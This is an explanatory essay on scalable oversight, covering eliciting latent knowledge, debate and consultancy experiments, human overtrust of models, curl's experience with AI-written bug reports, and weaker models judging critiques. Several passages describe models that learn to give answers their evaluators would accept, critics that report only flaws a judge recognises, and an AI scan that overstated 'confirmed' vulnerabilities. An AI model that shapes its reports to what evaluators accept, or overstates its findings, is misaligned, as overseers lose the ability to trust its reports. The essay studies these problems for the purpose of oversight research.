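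To predict that video, the system has to take the fake into account somewhere in its calculations, so in that sense it has the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is to train an added part of the system, the *reporter*, to pass on this information when asked questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

"The diamond is gone" is a short claim that any judge can understand, so the difficulty lies in the evidence. The judge can't check the claim by looking, and the full explanation may depend on facts that no human knows. Developers also can't easily train the reporter to be honest, because they can reward correct answers only where people know what happened, and two very different reporters do equally well on those questions. One translates the system's information into human terms, so it would report a theft that people can't detect. The other predicts what a person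 would conclude from the video and gives that answer, so it would not report the theft.

Christiano and colleagues consider using AI to help people understand more. They generously assume that methods such as debate produce assistants that do research and honestly explain the results as well as they can. People then learn new things about the world and use this knowledge to operate the vault in ways they would not have understood before. Since they know what they did, they can label these new cases correctly. A reporter that relies on people's old understanding gives wrong answers on these cases in training, so training should eliminate it.

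Their counterexample is that ordinary machine learning may acquire knowledge with less computation than any process that produces explanations. They compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. They want a method that needs only a little more computation than building the vault system, because otherwise developers will be tempted to do without it. Within that limit, human understanding may improve a great deal and still fall short of the system's. A reporter that gives the best conclusion people could reach with all this help would then answer every training question correctly but fail later, when the system tampered with the camera in a way that no available explanation covers.

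They next ask whether people could skip the explanations and adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. People could then predict the videos perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was there.

This is a deeper problem than the expertise gap in the drug example, where pharmacologists had the knowledge the judge lacked and could teach it. Here the knowledge may not exist in any form that people could feasibly be taught.

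The argument is about the worst case, though. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible situation in which it fails, and they concede that somebody might yet show that people could learn whatever such a system learns. So the counterexample shows that explanations can't guarantee that people will find every flaw, but it doesn't show how many flaws in real answers people would miss even with an explanation.

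Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved a related theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training method that relies only on feedback about an AI system's behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept. They add that people can lack knowledge even when they see everything the system sees. For example, a drone might send its operator all its laser measurements, but the operator can't work out an object's shape from them, while the drone can.

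A critic rewarded according to the judge's verdict could fail in the same way, by learning to report only the flaws that the judge would recognise. The theorem rules out only certainty, so such training could still produce an honest critic most of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings.

### A real defect of unknown size

Sometimes the critic can state the flaw and the judge can confirm it, but neither knows how much it matters. The argument about single-hose air conditioners is an example.

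In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth describes a plan to test how much a second hose would help an air conditioner. With one hose, the air conditioner carries heat away by blowing indoor air outside, and warm outside air then replaces it. A second hose lets it draw in outside air to carry the heat away instead.

Christiano estimated what a single-hose unit loses by comparing the heat that leaves with each unit of exhaust air and the heat that comes back with the air that replaces it:

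share of cooling lost = (outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

If it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is at 120°F, the loss is 10/40, or a quarter. The same machine with two hoses would then increase the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures by a third. Christiano predicted an improvement of 33% to 43%. Wentworth was about 90% confident that the improvement would be at least 50%, and his best guess was 100%.

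Published tests didn't settle the matter. The official ratings suggested a 20% to 30% difference in efficiency, but gave 80% of the weight to conditions in which the outside air was only 3°F warmer than the room. A consumer guide had found little difference, but measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine.

Wentworth then fitted a second hose made of cardboard to his own air conditioner, on a day when it was 85–88°F outside. He reported the measurements in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). The size of the improvement depends heavily on how one does the calculation. With the fan on high, his data give three answers:

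| Measure of cooling | One hose | Two hoses | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees below the outside temperature | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| The same, minus the 13.1°F difference with the machine off | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |
| Degrees below the room's own temperature with the machine off | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

Wentworth had committed to the first measure in advance, and by that measure both predictions were wrong. But the room was 13°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, perhaps because of cooler rooms next door, so the air conditioner didn't cause most of the difference. He preferred the third measure because the outside temperature had dropped by the time he ran the test with the machine off, but he warned readers to be suspicious of this choice because he made it after seeing the results. Christiano's formula gives the third measure some support, since it predicts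 an improvement of between 75% and 180% at the temperatures Wentworth measured. The true figure is probably nearer to double than to 19%, but we can't conclude much more from one afternoon in one bedroom.

Even an exact measurement of the defect wouldn't settle how bad it is. Wentworth thought a second hose was obviously worth having, even if it helped much less than he believed, because a hose costs at most $20 and the machine costs $300 to $500. A commenter who had designed consumer products replied that the single-hose version had already made the room comfortable on a hot day, which is what people buy an air conditioner for. So the judge needs measurements to learn how large the defect is, and can't decide whether it matters without also knowing what the buyer wants.

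### True critiques of trivial faults

A critic can do harm without saying anything false if the judge can't tell how serious a flaw is. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated standard omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Many of these omissions were presumably real, so a judge who checked only whether a step was missing would have upheld the critique and rejected a valid proof.

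Kong and colleagues distinguish *fatal* errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from *recoverable* ones, which the author could fix with a small correction. Their experts had to read every proof to the end, because the first error in an AI-written proof is often recoverable and the fatal one comes later. A critic that stops at the first flaw it can prove may therefore lead the judge to think the proof is better or worse than it is.

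Severity also seems harder to judge than correctness. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a model assessed plans for solving programming problems, using a correct solution for comparison. It agreed strongly with an expert about whether a plan was right and moderately about why it was wrong, but was less consistent about how serious the fault was. Longer critiques can make this worse, since McAleese and colleagues found them more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs.

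The judge can ask the critic to name a consequence of the flaw. "Step 4 doesn't consider n = 2" could be trivial or fatal, but "the theorem is false for n = 2" is clearly fatal, and the judge can often check it. This works when the consequence is definite, but in the air conditioner example it was a matter of degree, and someone had to measure it.

### Missing parts and poor plans

Confirming an omission in a long answer is much easier if the author can reply. Suppose a critic says a factory's 200-page safety plan never deals with power cuts. If the critic is wrong, the author can cite a page that covers them, and the judge only has to read that page. If an author who knows the plan well and wants to defend it can't find such a page, the omission is probably real.

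Current models often overlook such flaws. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, and 74 had errors of reasoning. Kong and colleagues suggest that models struggle to examine an argument as a whole. This explanation fits the structural errors well, but it fits the errors of reasoning less well because they include false statements and miscalculations that a reader could find in a single line.

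A plan can also be poor even when every part of it is defensible. Sometimes the critic can still find a short claim that shows this. Suppose a project has ten steps in a row, each with a 90% chance of finishing on time. A manager might reasonably approve every step, but if delays are independent, the chance that all ten finish on time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A judge who accepts the ten estimates can confirm this with a calculator.

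Other plans are poor because their priorities are wrong. If a research programme funds ten sensible projects and leaves out an eleventh that matters more than all of them, the critic can say so in one sentence, but the judge has to compare the value of all eleven to check it.

Saunders and colleagues give climate policy as a case where critiques may never become easier to check than the answer. Suppose the answer recommends a high carbon tax, and a critic objects that the tax will harm poor countries more than the warming it prevents would. To assess this, the judge needs to know how the tax would affect economic growth over several decades, which is hard to predict. The judge also needs to know how much damage the warming would cause, which depends on predictions about the climate and on how well future economies could cope. A critique of either estimate would raise more questions of the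 same kind. Training the judge in economics would only partly help, because economists disagree about these questions too.

Critics can still be useful here. If the plan adds up its tax revenue wrongly, the judge can easily confirm the mistake by checking the sum. But once critics have removed the plans with such mistakes, the judge still has to choose among the rest, which may differ mainly in ways that no critique can settle.

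Some of the remaining differences may be about what people want. One person objects that a plan costs too much and another that it does too little, and both may be right by their own standards. Saunders and colleagues note that in such cases every answer may be open to objection from someone. They suggest that a critic could list the possible objections, so that each person can pick out the ones they care about without having to think of them all.

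## Telling a true critique from a false one

Most critiques are either true or false, although people's objections to a policy can all be right by different standards. A capable model can write a plausible critique of almost any answer, so a critic's usefulness depends on how much more often the judge accepts true critiques than false ones.

### How many rejections are right

Suppose a critic writes one critique for each of 100 answers. Twenty answers are flawed, and each of their critiques names the real flaw. The other 80 are sound, so their critiques are false. The judge rejects an answer whenever he accepts its critique.

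A judge who accepts 90% of the true critiques rejects 18 of the 20 flawed answers. If he also accepts 30% of the false critiques, he rejects 24 sound answers, and 18 of his 42 rejections (43%) are right. If he instead accepts 5% of the false critiques, he rejects 4 sound answers, and 18 of his 22 rejections (82%) are right.

With the 30% rate, the judge would have made fewer mistakes by ignoring the critic. Accepting all 100 answers leads to 20 mistakes. Listening to the critic leads to 26, because the judge rejects 24 sound answers and still accepts two flawed ones. The critic is useful only if accepting a flawed answer is more than a third worse than rejecting a sound one.

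If t is the share of true critiques that the judge accepts and f the share of false ones, then

odds that a rejected answer is flawed = (flawed answers / sound answers) × (t / f).

The odds start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A judge with t = 90% and f = 30% multiplies them by three, which gives 3 to 4, or 43%. If t and f are equal, the odds don't change, and the judge might as well have picked answers to reject at random:

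| Judge | True critiques accepted | False critiques accepted | Right rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks well | 90% | 5% | 18 of 22 |
| Checks badly | 90% | 30% | 18 of 42 |
| Believes every critique | 100% | 100% | 20 of 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 10 of 50 |

*Discrimination* is the tendency to accept true critiques more often than false ones. A judge can become more or less willing to accept critiques without getting better at discriminating. Warning him that the answers are full of mistakes will probably make him accept more critiques of both kinds, and warning him that the critic makes things up will probably make him accept fewer. The first warning would seem to help in an experiment that used only flawed answers, and the second would seem to help in one that used only sound answers.

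*Deference*, which means taking the critic's word without checking, is useless here because the critic objects to everything. If the critic instead reported 18 of the 20 flaws and raised false alarms about only eight of the 80 sound answers, a judge who believed every report would be right in 18 of 26 rejections (69%). But the judge wouldn't notice if the critic started raising more false alarms.

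Judges need to be better at rejecting false critiques when fewer of the answers are flawed. If only two answers in 100 are flawed, a judge who accepts 90% of true critiques and 5% of false ones will reject an average of 1.8 flawed answers and 4.9 sound ones, so only 27% of the rejections are right. For half of the rejections to be right, the judge would have to accept fewer than 2% of the false critiques.

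A second judge can help. If two judges each accept 90% of true critiques and 30% of false ones, and an answer fails only when both accept the critique, together they accept 81% of true critiques and 9% of false ones, and 69% of the rejections in the original example are right. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose something similar for academic conferences, where somebody else would check a reviewer's critique before it counts towards a decision. They offer an argument for this but no experiment. The 69% assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes, but a false critique persuasive enough to fool one of them will often fool the other.

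### Jurors who hear an opposing expert

American courts depend on a version of the idea that a weaker judge can check a flaw once it is pointed out. In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. The justices thought that if some got in anyway, cross-examination and opposing evidence would protect the jury.

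In a 2008 experiment, Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert protects the jury. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. For some jurors, this was the only expert testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version specifically discussed the defence expert's methods.

The prosecution's opposing expert made jurors more sceptical but no better at telling good research from bad. Jurors convicted more often whenever there was an opposing expert, however good the defence's research was. Whether the expert discussed the methods made no difference. If the safeguard had worked, the expert should have hurt the defence mainly when its research was flawed.

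The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, in which Kovera looks back on three decades of such research, reports that a second study in 2009 also found no improvement in jurors' decisions. Jurors who heard an opposing expert doubted that scientists generally accepted the research, and then doubted both experts. Sound research attracts critics too, so the existence of a dispute isn't much evidence of a flaw, though the jurors' reaction is understandable if they couldn't follow the dispute.

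Lawyers don't seem to choose well when to raise such disputes. Kovera and two colleagues had attorneys read a description of an expert's study, which had serious flaws in some versions and not in others. About the same share planned to ask the court to exclude the testimony whichever version they read (95% overall). They also questioned the design of the good study as often as they questioned the flawed ones. This resembles the arithmetic example, where every answer gets a critique.

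One exception was a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and how each one undermined its conclusions. This helped jurors distinguish good research from bad. Cross-examination helped jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable or that a study didn't measure what it was meant to.

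The missing control group may be easier to confirm. Once a juror knows what a control group is, he can check the study's description for one, but he would need to know much more psychology to decide whether a questionnaire really measures hostility. The experiments differed in other ways, though, so this explanation is a guess.

In another mock trial, 155 jurors read invalid testimony about matching hairs, and those who also read a defence expert's reply were more likely to acquit. This result seems more favourable to opposing experts, but none of the jurors read valid testimony, so the experiment can't show whether the reply would have turned them against that too, as happened in Levett and Kovera's experiment.

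Mock jurors reading a transcript have less at stake than real ones, and a verdict depends on more than one expert. Still, these are some of the few experiments in which researchers varied whether the criticised work was actually flawed.

### Taking the model's word for it

AI judges often go wrong because they trust too much. People who know a model is usually right may accept its answer even when asked to check it.

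Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They thought people's cross-examination of the model had contributed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found reasons to doubt this. On exam questions from many subjects, people who got the answer right had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who got it wrong (5.6). People did best when they sent none. A follow-up with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

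Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went with the model. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone checking anything. If a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, he scores about 48% alone. If the model gets 70% right, including 70% of the ones he doesn't know, the strategy gives him 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, which is nine points more than the model alone. If the model instead gets 95% right, the strategy gives him 96.5%, which is only one and a half points more than the model.

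The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so the conversations could have helped even though the longer ones more often ended in mistakes. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the improvement. They found no such pattern for questions about long stories. People had no time to read those stories in full, so they could rarely answer from their own knowledge.

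They then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people and two-choice questions that few of them could answer unaided. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who discussed the questions with a model were right only 69% of the time. A second group first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), adds that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

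People who scored 69% may still have had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Because the model was right 75% of the time, a person has to overturn wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones to do better than accepting every answer. Someone who overturns 30% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones can partly tell them apart, but gains 7.5 points and loses 13.5, which gives a score of 69%.

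### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, people had more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions over several weeks on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct, and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate.

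Half of them also received research guidance, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The guidance didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. In the first of two waves of participants, the guided group did significantly worse, but in the second there was no real difference.

People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. Many commented that they had found nothing to contradict it. One had gone through all the suggested questions, found no information against the answer, and concluded that the AI must be correct.

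Finding no flaw is some evidence that an answer is right, and the better the search, the stronger the evidence. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing should raise his confidence only from 75% to 79%. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 63%, because it drops to zero in the fifth of cases where the research reveals the mistake. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers went up. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

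Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, but the guidance seems to have shrunk this difference. Guided participants moved less towards right answers than the others did, and just as much towards wrong ones. General scepticism would at least have made them move less towards wrong answers too. The effect was small and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it may not replicate.

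The guidance was also not very good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions would point a non-expert towards the right answer. More importantly, the guidance listed things to look up instead of pointing out flaws. Nobody told participants, for example, that step three of the answer misstated the hearsay rule, so they had to find the flaw themselves and understand enough law or surgery to recognise it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people trust a usually reliable model too much, but weaker evidence about what they would do with a precise critique.

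### When somebody argues the other side

Debate gives the judge the missing critique, because one of the two models has the job of attacking the wrong answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Their 68 judges were ordinary Americans, half of whom held mainstream views about the disease and half of whom doubted those views. The judges first said whether a claim was true. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy, the consultant, arguing for a side chosen at random. The models had reference sources and cited them.

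After a debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2%. After consultancy, they were right 60.0% of the time, down from 61.4%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 15 points among people with mainstream views and about five points among the doubters, though the smaller gap could be chance. Rahman and colleagues also tried debate on claims about climate change, but with AI models as judges, so the results for people cover only COVID-19.

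A consultant who disagrees with the judge's first answer is in effect criticizing it. Judges gave up their own wrong answer 74.7% of the time when the consultant was right, and their own right answer 50.7% of the time when the consultant was wrong. So they could tell true critiques from false ones, but not very well. In the example with 20 flawed answers out of 100, if a judge accepted critiques at these rates, only 27% of the answers they rejected would be flawed, compared with 20% if they rejected answers at random.

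Debate seems to have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least if they held mainstream views. The figures imply that these people gave up a wrong first answer about 43% of the time after a debate and 42% after consultancy. But they gave up a right one only 13% of the time after a debate, compared with 36% after consultancy. If debate had just made people more stubborn, they would have kept more of their wrong answers too.

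Their confidence was still not very accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. Always saying "50%" would score 0.25, so confidence after a debate was only slightly more accurate than that, and confidence after consultancy was less accurate.

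These results look more encouraging than those of Recchia and colleagues, but the two experiments had very different baselines. A judge who always agreed with Rahman and colleagues' consultant would have scored 50%, because the consultant was wrong half the time by design. A judge who always agreed with GPT-4 on Recchia and colleagues' questions would have scored 75%. A method that brings people to 70% would therefore beat the first baseline but not the second.

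Which comparison is fairer depends on the purpose. If developers fear that a model will argue skilfully for something false, assigning sides at random is a reasonable way to test how judges cope with a dishonest adviser. If the model usually tries to be right, the judge could simply believe it, and a critic should help the judge do better than that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a scalable oversight method had beaten simply believing the model, when the judges were human and a leading model chose its own side.

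The tasks also differed. Most people had already heard arguments about masks and vaccines, and the debaters cited sources for their claims, but few people know any Lojban or the exceptions to the hearsay rule. Rahman and colleagues' judges also had someone to point out the flaws in each argument, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants had to search for problems themselves. An experiment that gave debates on legal and surgical questions to people who already knew the model's own answer would show which of these differences matters most.

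### What false critiques cost

Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict has to spend time on false critiques. The volunteers and staff behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have learned how much time this can take. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates that curl has about 30 billion installations, so its security flaws are serious. Outsiders report suspected flaws, and a small security team decides whether they are real. The team knows the code about as well as anyone, so its main limitation is time.

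From 2019, curl paid rewards for genuine reports of security flaws, and this worked well for several years. Then people began to submit AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. In May 2025, Stenberg said that curl had never received a valid security report produced with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's reports were what he calls AI slop, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. So most of the false reports weren't obviously written by AI, though he suspected that many of these were too. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each.

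Each report takes the curl team 1.5 to 12 hours of work. If one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg had little success discouraging false reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. The project ended its rewards at the start of 2026. A false report wastes hours of the team's time, but the sender loses very little, so even a small chance of a reward can make it worth sending.

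Some of the critics were useful, even in 2025. That autumn the team worked through 809 possible problems that two AI code analysers, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, told his mailing list that about 15% were real and led to fixes. That is about 120 improvements to the code, but the team also had to assess nearly 700 reports that led to no fix.

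### Reports that come with a demonstration

By April 2026 the invented flaws had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that nearly every report now involved AI and that most were very good. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to 15% or 16%, and more of the remaining reports described real bugs that weren't security problems. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

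Several things had changed at once, so we can't say exactly why the reports improved. Ending the rewards probably drove away some people who were only after money. But developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement than curl's decision does.

Reports now also often include a *reproducer*, a small program or set of commands meant to trigger the alleged fault. Stenberg points out in *ignore the slop* that writing one used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two. If a report says that a certain server reply makes curl crash, a maintainer can run the reproducer to check. If curl doesn't crash, the maintainer can usually move on to the next report after making sure that the setup was right.

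Requiring a reproducer with each report greatly reduces the time lost to false critiques. Suppose one person can run a reproducer in ten minutes and the result settles the matter. Even if only one report in 20 is genuine, the team then spends a little over three hours per genuine report, instead of 30 or more. The requirement also shifts some of the work to the critic, who has to make the fault happen before reporting it. But the judge will miss real flaws that are hard to trigger, such as those that depend on rare timing.

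However, a reproducer only proves that the program behaves as the report claims. Someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is a flaw, and how serious it is. In May 2026, the curl team received the results of a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model. The results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

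A larger scan that November shows the same difficulty more clearly. As Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports, an Anthropic service sent the project 45 alleged vulnerabilities together with reproducers. The team's verdicts were:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only five (11%) were right that it was a vulnerability, so how well the critic did depends on which claim one counts. The team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with the 15% or 16% from the spring.

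The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers noticed because they knew how that part of curl was supposed to work. A judge who didn't know this, and who had just confirmed 20 other reports from the same source, might well have accepted the change.

True critiques also take time to check. By May 2026 the project was receiving more than one security report a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. Many of the later reports described combinations of options that no real user was likely to try. Since late October, the project has asked people to submit all but the most serious reports publicly, partly so that more people can help check them.

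## Weaker models as judges of critiques

Researchers who study human judges can't choose how much less the judge knows than the critic, and they often can't be sure which critiques are true. Using a weaker model as the judge reduces both difficulties. Researchers can choose a model that solves, say, half as many problems as the critic, and they can score every verdict if the problems have known answers. But a model may fail in different ways from a person, so we can usually learn more about human judges from why the model did well or badly than from the percentage of verdicts it got right.

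### Judging an answer before anyone criticises it

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models judge answers without a critic's help. Fifteen models, all now outdated, answered 4,444 questions in mathematics, college-level knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15.

Stronger models made mistakes that were harder to catch. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently, so a judge looking for inconsistencies will find none.

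On harder questions, judges wrongly rejected more correct answers, but they weren't consistently worse at rejecting wrong ones. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, which is unreliable when the judge can't solve it. On hard questions, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections.

Better judges helped least on the hardest questions. Zhou and colleagues scored each judge by averaging the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On hard mathematics questions, this score levelled off at around 65%, even for judges much better at mathematics. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than a small open model.

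A human rater who solves a problem alone and compares results would probably have the same trouble, and hiring a somewhat better rater might not fix it. That strengthens the case for using a critic. But none of these judges received a critique, so we don't know how many of the consistent-looking mistakes they would have recognised if told which case was missing.

### GPT-3.5 as a judge of mathematics

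The most optimistic result about weak judges comes from *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. Marro and colleagues had eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other seven models tried to answer each question, which gave 2,464 question-answer pairs. The researchers then removed defective questions and those answered wrongly by the model that wrote them, which left 1,897 pairs.

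The model that wrote the question then acted as the critic. It could accept the answer or allege a flaw, and the answering model could defend its answer for up to five turns. The six other models voted on the critique. If they disagreed about the verdict or the reason for it, a person decided.

GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the mathematics questions correctly, according to GPT-5.4, a later model that the researchers used as a stand-in for the truth. Yet when GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators, it mostly agreed with them, and its verdicts produced the same ranking of the eight models. With other models as adjudicators, the ranking changed by at most one swap between adjacent models. Marro and colleagues conclude that judging a critique is easier than answering the question.

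The ranking is weak evidence for this, because only 44 critiques of answers, about 2% of the 1,897 outcomes, reached a human adjudicator. Deciding those 44 by coin toss would have changed about 22 verdicts, or roughly three for each model in the ranking. That is unlikely to reorder models that differ as much as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2.

Nearly all the critiques were also true, at least according to the procedure. The critics alleged a flaw in 618 answers. The six judges unanimously upheld 566 of these critiques and unanimously rejected ten. The final totals imply that the human adjudicators upheld about 27 of the rest. So a judge who upheld every critique without reading it would have agreed with the final verdict about 96% of the time.

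Marro and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4 agreed with GPT-3.5 on 95.3% of critiques. They give an F1 score as well, which is

F1 = 2h / (2h + d),

where h is the share of cases in which both models say the flaw is real, and d is the share in which they disagree. Cases in which both say there is no flaw don't count towards h. GPT-3.5's F1 score is 0.976. This is what the formula gives if every single agreement was about a real flaw: 2 × 0.953 / (2 × 0.953 + 0.047) = 0.976. The scores of the other seven models fit the same pattern almost exactly. The comparison must therefore have included hardly any critiques that both models rejected, and it can't show whether GPT-3.5 would recognise a false one.

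The flaws were probably also easy to catch. GPT-5.4 graded 97% to 99% of the four strongest models' answers as correct, compared with 16% to 45% for the other four. If all eight models answered the same number of questions, the weaker four produced about 96% of the wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models make the mistakes that are easiest to catch. The critics may have been much stronger than GPT-3.5, but the critiques it judged were mostly of answers from GPT-4o and similar or weaker models.

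The judges also had instructions to treat a critique as confirmed if the answering model conceded or fixed the problem. A judge could therefore reach the right verdict by noticing the concession, without following any mathematics.

In one example, an answer about operators called the Hilbert–Schmidt norm the "trace norm". The answering model admitted the mistake, and five of the six judges upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 rejected it with a confidence of four out of five, even though its own explanation concluded that the critique was valid. That one vote was enough to send the case to a human.

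The human adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and skip questions outside their competence. They spent about 90 hours on 186 critiques, including some from preliminary experiments, or roughly half an hour each. A second person reviewed verdicts that the first was unsure about.

Letting human judges skip questions makes sense for getting reliable labels, but it removes the cases where they lack expertise. Since people never saw the unanimous verdicts, nobody would have noticed if all six models had made the same mistake. Having people review a random sample of those verdicts would have been an easy way to check.

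The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a person who couldn't have answered a question can probably still help to rank models when most critiques are true and the answering model often admits its mistakes. Wrong verdicts matter more in training, because each one rewards or penalises a particular answer.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used tasks whose answers a program can check. They took 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. One model wrote an answer. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, the model defended its answer and there was no critic.

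Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for accepting right answers and another for rejecting wrong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything is correct 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it never rejects a wrong answer. A judge that accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones scores 0.71. If a critic helps that judge reject ten more wrong answers and its other verdicts stay the same, the score rises to 0.83, a gain of 12 points.

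The critic helped in three of five pairings:

| Critic and judge | Task | Solved alone (critic, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
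| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. The gain in the top row falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets a simpler prompt, so the exact sizes don't mean very much.

In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more sceptical. A critic can also help by agreeing that an answer is correct. Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct answers when it judged alone, and the largest change in its verdicts with a critic was that it accepted more of them.

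Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says rather than just summarise it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two.

The gap between how well a model judges answers and how well it solves problems didn't predict whether a pairing succeeded. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time, and this gap was large in the failed pairings too. The critic can help only if it judges answers better than the weaker model does alone.

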